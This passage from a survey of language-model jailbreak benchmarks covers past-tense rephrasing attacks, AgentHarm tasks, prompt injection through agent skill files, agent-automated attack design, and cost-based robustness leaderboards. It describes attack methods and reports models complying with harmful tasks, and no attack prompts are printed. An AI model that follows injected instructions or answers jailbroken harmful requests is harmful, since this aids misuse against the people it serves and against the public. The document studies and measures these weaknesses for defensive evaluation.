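| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% |

The researchers also tried GCG prompts from JailbreakBench's archive on GPT-4o. With Llama-3-70B as judge, the stored prompts succeeded on 1% of the behaviors, compared with 65% for the past-tense questions. Both tests used the same behaviors and judge, so the gap is good evidence that a model can resist an archive of known attacks and still be easy to jailbreak.

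The 88% needs more caution because taking the best of 20 attempts gives the judge 20 chances to mistake a failure for a success. If a judge wrongly accepted 2% of failed attempts and its mistakes were independent, 20 failed attempts per behavior would produce at least one false success on a third of behaviors. But a single attempt already succeeded on 57% of the behaviors on GPT-4o, so such mistakes cannot explain most of the result.

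R2D2's 23% on direct requests is higher than the 6% HarmBench reported for it under GCG. The two figures come from different tests, so the gap surely doesn't mean that GCG makes R2D2 safer.

Developers can fix the past-tense weakness once they know of it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 to refuse past-tense versions of 50 behaviors and tested it on the other 50. When these refusals made up 5% of the training examples, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%, but the model's refusals of JailbreakBench's harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%. When they made up 2%, the attack succeeded 24% of the time and the model refused 6% of the harmless requests. Retesting with the same attack would show a large improvement, but not whether the model had become harder to jailbreak in other ways.

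The study also tested o1-mini and o1-preview, OpenAI's first models to work through a chain of reasoning before answering. The attack's success rate was 84% on o1-mini and 78% on o1-preview with GPT-4 as the judge, and 50% on both with Llama-3-70B as the judge. Many of the answers counted as successes were too general to be much use to an attacker. Andriushchenko and Flammarion called for closer assessment of how useful such answers are.

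### From harmful answers to harmful actions

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as email or a web browser, that it can use over many steps. A jailbroken agent has to carry out a task, so a test can check what it did as well as what it wrote. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, expanded to 440 variants. Each task requires two to eight tools, all of which are harmless imitations of real ones.

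Most of the grading consists of handwritten checks, such as whether the agent wrote to the right address. A language model judges only narrow points, such as whether an email is on topic. The harm score is the average grade, with partial credit for incomplete tasks. The researchers keep 30% of the tasks private to detect whether models have trained on the public ones.

The attack was the template from the adaptive study, with small changes for tool use:

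| Model | Harm score, no attack | Harm score, template | Refusals, no attack | Refusals, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 72.7% | 48.9% | 13.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 68.7% | 85.2% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 80.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 11.1% | 6.6% | 83.7% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% | 4.3% | 91.2% | 92.0% |

Mistral Large 2 complied with most harmful tasks even without a jailbreak. Under attack, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it did not refuse, compared with 82.0% on harmless versions of the tasks, so the jailbreak had not made it less capable. These scores are firmer evidence of capability than a chat judge's opinion that an answer looks detailed, although completing a task with simulated tools is easier than doing it in the real world.

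The template is a static attack, used once per task and unchanged across models. It had no effect on Llama 3.1 405B and made Claude 3 Haiku refuse more often. The original template scored 0% on earlier Llama models until random search raised that to 100%, so Llama 3.1 405B's 4.3% is weak evidence of robustness. The low score also partly reflects difficulty using the tools, since the model scored only 38.6% on the harmless tasks.

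When the system prompt included an instruction to refuse malicious requests, the template's harm score on GPT-4o fell from 72.7% to 9.5%. This 63-point drop is larger than the gap between GCG's two scores on Llama 2. The same instruction made almost no difference on Mistral Large 2. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues note that they had not tuned the template against this instruction and that a better template might exist.

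They also rewrote some of the tasks as chat questions. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat versions but only 50.0% of the agent versions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5% and 88.6%. Kumar and Maple (2026) found a far larger gap in *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*. Four models behind a coding agent gave harmful answers to 8 of 816 direct chat requests, but to all 816 when the same requests were part of a longer coding task. Both results suggest that a chat benchmark like JailbreakBench can overstate how safe a model is as an agent.

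Later benchmarks added attackers other than the user. Kumar and Maple describe a group of tests, including OS-Harm (2025), that cover deliberate misuse, unsafe behavior and prompt injection in agents that use tools or operate computers. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads while working for somebody else. *Skill-Inject* (2026) tests injections in skill files, which tell an agent how to do a particular kind of job. It pairs 71 injections with real tasks to make 202 test cases.

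Thirty of these injections are plainly harmful, while the other 41 could be legitimate in some circumstances, so an agent that rejects everything suspicious also fails at useful work. *Skill-Inject* also varies what the attacker may change, from a single line in the file to an added script and the file's description. The size of the permitted change is part of the threat model, as it is for RobustBench's images.

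Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, who wrote the adaptive-attack study, now work at different institutions. Andriushchenko leads an AI safety and alignment group at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, according to Foresight Institute's page *Maksym Andriushchenko*. His slides for a September 2025 talk say that he studied robustness for his doctorate, then spent two years on language-model safety, and now works on the "Science of AI Safety" (Andriushchenko, 2025). The topics listed for prospective research trainees on MATS's page *Maksym Andriushchenko* include the risks of automating AI research and how to measure agents' abilities on long tasks. Croce is an assistant professor at Aalto University in Finland and studies models that handle both images and text. Flammarion leads a laboratory at EPFL.

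### Automating the adaptive attack

*Claudini* (2026), which Andriushchenko co-wrote, uses AI agents to design attacks. An agent starts with more than 30 published attack methods and their results, writes a new method, tests it within a fixed computing budget, and uses the result to plan the next attempt. The attacks need full access to the target model.

One target was an OpenAI model with public weights that screens messages for unsafe content. On 40 unseen requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the agent's best method succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the best published method. Another target was a Meta model trained to resist prompt injection. The agent's best method succeeded against it 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method.

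Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *Claudini* presents its procedure as an automated form of adaptive attack and proposes it as the minimum test for any new defense. The result on OpenAI's model supports the claim that the procedure is adaptive, since the agent developed its attack against that model. For Meta's model, the agent produced only a better static attack, because it had developed the method on unrelated models and a different task.

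Most of the agents' progress came from recombining and tuning published methods, and they did much worse without the library. Two runs against OpenAI's model reached 75% and 80% with very different algorithms, so one run does not establish the worst case either. A benchmark could still fix the agent, its library and its computing budget, and let the attack vary by defense.

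## The case for and against a standard jailbreak leaderboard

In early 2025, two groups of researchers independently argued that robustness research on language models was repeating the mistakes of earlier work on image models, under harder conditions. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) compared the two fields in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached largely the same conclusion in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Florian Tramèr, one of Rando's co-authors, also worked on JailbreakBench.

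### What the image method relied on

Schwinn and colleagues define how vulnerable a model $f$ is at an input $x$ as the largest change in its output that an attacker can cause:

$$\max_{\tilde{x}\,\in\,C(x)} d\big(f(x),\,f(\tilde{x})\big).$$

Here $C(x)$ is the set of altered inputs the attacker may use, and $d$ measures the distance between two outputs. For images, researchers had a workable version of every part of this expression. Their objections are, in effect, that each part is now in doubt.

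Jailbreak researchers have no agreed limit $C(x)$ on prompts. The limit on images never described real attackers well, but it gave everyone the same problem to work on. Researchers could also check an image evaluation by removing the limit. An attacker could then always fool the classifier by swapping in a different picture, so a failed attack meant the evaluation was faulty. On a language model, an unlimited attack can fail because nobody has found the right prompt, so this check no longer works. Some successful jailbreaks are also meaningless. Rando and colleagues give the example of asking a model to repeat harmful text that the attacker supplied.

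The distance $d$ is unclear because developers disagree about what a model should refuse. For example, HarmBench counts reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, but some developers never trained their models to avoid it. Such a model loses points even though no attack changed its behavior. In image classification, by contrast, labeling a deer as a horse is a mistake for any model.

The strongest attack is also harder to find for language models. Gradient attacks reliably broke undefended image classifiers of any size, so withstanding one was evidence of robustness. In early 2025, automated attacks often failed even against language models with no added defense, and skilled people did better. Schwinn and colleagues also expected fewer independent researchers to check published defenses. Such researchers had broken more than 50 image defenses, but the work is expensive for language models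 because even the smallest in common benchmarks have around seven billion parameters.

Finally, the model $f$ may change. Companies updated some closed models soon after a 2023 paper presented attacks that transferred to them. Outsiders could not tell whether the models had become more robust or a filter had started blocking the known prompts. RobustBench avoided this problem by archiving the networks.

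### The case for smaller questions

Schwinn and colleagues still want public leaderboards, but with simpler tests. They suggest testing one narrow harm at a time, such as whether a model can be made to use slurs, which a program can detect without a judge. They favor open models, and ask companies for research versions of closed models that stay fixed for a guaranteed period. They also propose training a model to withhold a key unless it receives a secret input. Researchers would then know that a successful attack exists and could measure how close each search method comes to finding it, much as the organizers of the 2024 competition did with their planted phrases.

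They also give the main argument against their own proposal, that simple tests can miss what matters in practice. People found the past-tense weakness by experimenting on real models, and an optimizer working on a slur test would probably have missed it. Commercial systems also surround the model with filters and monitoring, which a test of the model alone leaves out.

Rando and colleagues resolve part of this conflict by separating two reasons for doing the research. They argue that a warning about a real vulnerability can be useful even if "harmful" has no exact definition, but that research aimed at scientific understanding should study a formally defined problem, like the one the 8/255 limit provided for images. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but think robustness against the best attack has barely improved.

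These arguments about what a score can mean are largely convincing, but they can't establish how well a particular model resists attack. Schwinn and colleagues promised to revisit their position after a year or more, and several benchmarks from 2026 now provide relevant evidence.

### MLCommons: how much worse a model gets under attack

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, compares each model's responses to plain harmful requests with its responses to the same requests rewritten using known jailbreak techniques. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tests eight open-weight models on 264 requests, 24 in each of 11 categories. The results cover eleven attacks because the judge could not handle a twelfth.

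The resilience gap is the share of safe responses to the plain requests minus the share of safe responses under attack. Across all eight models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, so

$$\text{resilience gap} = (100 - 11.08) - (100 - 18.65) = 88.92 - 81.35 = 7.57 \text{ points}.$$

This comparison partly addresses the problem of unclear goals. If a developer never meant a model to refuse a request, the model will probably answer both the plain and attacked versions, so those answers do not widen the gap. The gap also reveals weaknesses that a plain safety test would miss. The models gave unsafe responses to only three of the 192 plain requests about violent crime (1.56%), but 16.67% of their responses were unsafe under attack.

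The gap varied widely between models. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points. If all eight models count equally in the overall average, the five larger ones must have averaged about zero. Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain requests.

A negative gap may reflect real robustness, but Maple and colleagues list other explanations that their data cannot rule out. The model may not have understood the rewritten request, or the judge may not have understood the response. The model may also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the underlying request is harmless.

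Averaging over attacks can also produce a negative gap. Suppose a model gives unsafe responses to 10% of plain requests, to 5% under each of ten weak attacks, and to 50% under one strong attack. Its average under attack is 9.1%, so its gap is −0.9 points, even though an attacker who picked the strong attack would succeed half the time. The real attacks differed greatly in strength. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, while the rate for several other categories was only 12% to 15%.

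Other evidence suggests that at least one of the negative gaps is misleading. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards were brittle under adversarial testing. Their organization, the research nonprofit FAR.AI, later used a jailbroken copy of the model to write harmful requests for its benchmark.

The judge is another source of doubt. On 859 human-labeled responses, it flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. If those rates applied to the whole benchmark, the judge would have reported at least 37.9% of responses as unsafe, even for perfectly safe models. It reported 11.08% and 18.65%, so its error rates on the benchmark must be different, and nobody can use the published rates to correct the gap. The labeled responses all came from jailbreak attempts, which are harder to judge than plain refusals.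 If the judge makes more mistakes under attack, the gap could be either too wide or too narrow.

Maple and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as precise, although they consider the judge stable enough for relative grades. The gap has narrowed from 19.8 points in the 2025 version, but they warn against reading this as progress, since the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed.

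### FAR.AI: what a jailbreak costs to find

FAR.AI's benchmark, described in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), measures how much an attacker would have to spend. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced tester. The requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

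They count a combination as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of these five domains. The results from July 2026 split the four models into two groups:

| Model | Found by random search (1,000 tried) | Found by the expert (500 tried) | Cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
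| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

The $58 and $278 are simple averages, the money spent on the search divided by the number of jailbreaks found. For each domain, Timm and colleagues also estimate what an attacker who needs only one jailbreak would pay:

$$\text{cost} = \bar{c}\,\times\,\big[K_1+\bar{s}\,(K-K_1)\big]\,\times\,\frac{|V|}{\sum_{v} w_v}\,\times\, r .$$

The first factor, $\bar{c}$, is the average price of one attempt. The second is the average number of attempts per combination. The attacker first tries each combination on $K_1=8$ requests and continues to $K=103$ only if at least half succeed, which happens for a share $\bar{s}$ of combinations. If one in ten passes this screen, the attacker needs an average of 17.5 attempts per combination instead of 103. The third factor is the number of combinations the attacker can expect to try, where $|V|$ is the size of the pool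 and $w_v$ is the chance that combination $v$ passes both tests. The last factor, $r$, raises the cost when the successful combinations are near-copies of one another.

Measuring the effort needed to break a model can distinguish between models with the same attack success rate. The adaptive attacks of 2024 reached a 100% success rate on several models, so those models could not be ranked by it, although some had taken far more work to break than others. Effort also matters in practice, because an attacker who is refused by one model can move on to one that is easier to break.

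The dollar figures depend heavily on how one defines the attacker. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, the launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $24, while the formula gives $206 for an attacker who screens combinations first and $954 for one who does not. The models ranked in the same order under every setting Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the dollar figures.

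None of these figures includes the cost of building FAR.AI's toolkit, hiring an expert or getting caught. The expert's combinations worked 77% of the time on Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% for random ones, so someone with the same skill might pay roughly a twelfth as much for attempts. The formula also uses the provider's prices, so if a company doubled them, its model would appear twice as costly to break without being any safer.

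The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound. When 1,000 random combinations all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would work, and Timm and colleagues convert a bound of this kind into dollars. A larger search that also found nothing would have produced a higher figure. They did not test attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which they say can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The result is therefore good evidence that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist known static attacks, but little evidence that they resist adaptive ones.

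Their scoring is strict, which makes the low costs more convincing but the failures to find jailbreaks less convincing. The automated judge wrongly accepted only 2.3% of failed attempts but missed 23.6% of successful ones. At those rates, a combination would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% threshold. In biology the judge missed a third of successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would be expected to score only about 67%. This may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The threshold was still reachable, since ten of the expert's combinations met it on the earlier Grok 4.3.

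The missing biology result also contradicts the launch post, which claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". The technical report requires success in only one domain.

Missed jailbreaks probably do not explain the zeros for Claude and GPT. When people checked 200 random responses from the slightly older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, they found no successful jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of work on layered defenses, such as filters on the model's inputs and outputs. Schwinn and colleagues had earlier named such filters as a defense that is possible for language models but was not for image classifiers. The FAR.AI result is evidence of progress against ordinary attackers, but it does not resolve Rando's doubts about the best possible attack.

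The results also offer some support for standardized tests. Across the ten model-domain combinations for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, random search and the expert found weaknesses in largely the same places (rank correlation 0.93), so a fixed search that takes few resources can be a useful guide to where a weak model will fail.

### Rankings from late 2026

FAR.AI's July test could not distinguish between the two strongest models it covered or measure any improvement over them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on its own tests and on internal and external attack testing. A benchmark cannot confirm that improvement if GPT-5.6 Sol already has no failures on it.

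Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* still shows differences between strong models. It covers the safeguards of 54 models against chemical and biological misuse and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, the chance for chemical weapons was 1.4% on GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan takes its attacks from public competitions, which is one answer to the objection that automated attacks are weaker than human ones.

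Even when a single attempt is unlikely to succeed, repeated attempts raise the chance that at least one will. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would succeed at least once about 25% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra and 69% of the time on Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures only illustrate why a one-attempt score doesn't measure the risk from a persistent attacker.

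Longer conversations can also change how models compare. Cisco tested 15 closed models with single-prompt and multi-turn attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had almost level attack success rates on single prompts, at 2.19% and 2.74%, but their multi-turn rates were 11.16% and 24.68%. Three of Amazon's models did better over several turns than on single prompts. Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode lowered its multi-turn rate by almost 45 points, so a ranking has to include each model's settings as well as its name.

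The newest ranking, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), appeared on 1 December. It combines four public evaluations with a new test of common jailbreak techniques and, like JailbreakBench, checks whether models answer harmless requests. But a single index doesn't show whether a model refuses too much or too little. Schwinn and colleagues criticized this kind of mixing.

### Whether to publish the prompts

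JailbreakBench published its prompts so others could reproduce results and train defenses. Most of the newer benchmarks keep at least some of theirs private. MLCommons withholds the prompts, the code and the names of the attacks, but offers access to authorized auditors and researchers. FAR.AI describes its techniques in general terms and gives an unredacted report to governments, AI developers and established security researchers on request. Gray Swan withholds its test items to keep them out of training data.

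The strongest reason to withhold a test is that, once published, it soon stops measuring what it was meant to measure. Developers can train on the prompts, deliberately or not, and tune a system to satisfy the judge. This worry is realistic because a small amount of training stopped the past-tense attack on GPT-3.5. The other reason is that published prompts can be misused and can't be taken back, so Maple and colleagues decided what to release by considering the worst realistic harm.

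The first drawback of withholding is that outsiders cannot check the work. Wu and colleagues could dispute half of a sample of JailbreakBench's successes because they had the responses. Few people can check MLCommons's results this way, although its judge has higher published error rates than JailbreakBench's. So far, a member organization has reviewed the attack code. The working group includes employees of companies that build models, among them Google DeepMind, and two of the eight models tested are Google's.

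Keeping prompts secret also limits which models a benchmark can cover. MLCommons tested only open-weight models, partly to protect its prompts by controlling data retention. Anyone who tests a closed model has to send the prompts to its developer, who could then learn from them. So FAR.AI's and Gray Swan's prompts are hidden from the public, but not necessarily from the companies whose models are ranked. MLCommons' harmful requests aren't entirely secret either, because it took them from a public practice set and then rewrote them.

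Keeping a jailbreak prompt private does not improve defenses unless the developer receives it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which sent its full report to the companies before publication, but an independent researcher may not have that option.

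Whether a benchmark should publish its prompts depends on its purpose. Publication is worth the risk if the benchmark compares attack algorithms or defenses on older open models, because those models can do limited harm and other researchers need to repeat the work. The prompts should stay private if it ranks current models on weapons or cyberattacks, with an independent group checking a sample of the verdicts. A benchmark can also publish only some of its tasks, as AgentHarm does. Maintainers could also replace their prompts regularly and publish the less dangerous old ones, which would let outsiders check past results without revealing the prompts in the next test.
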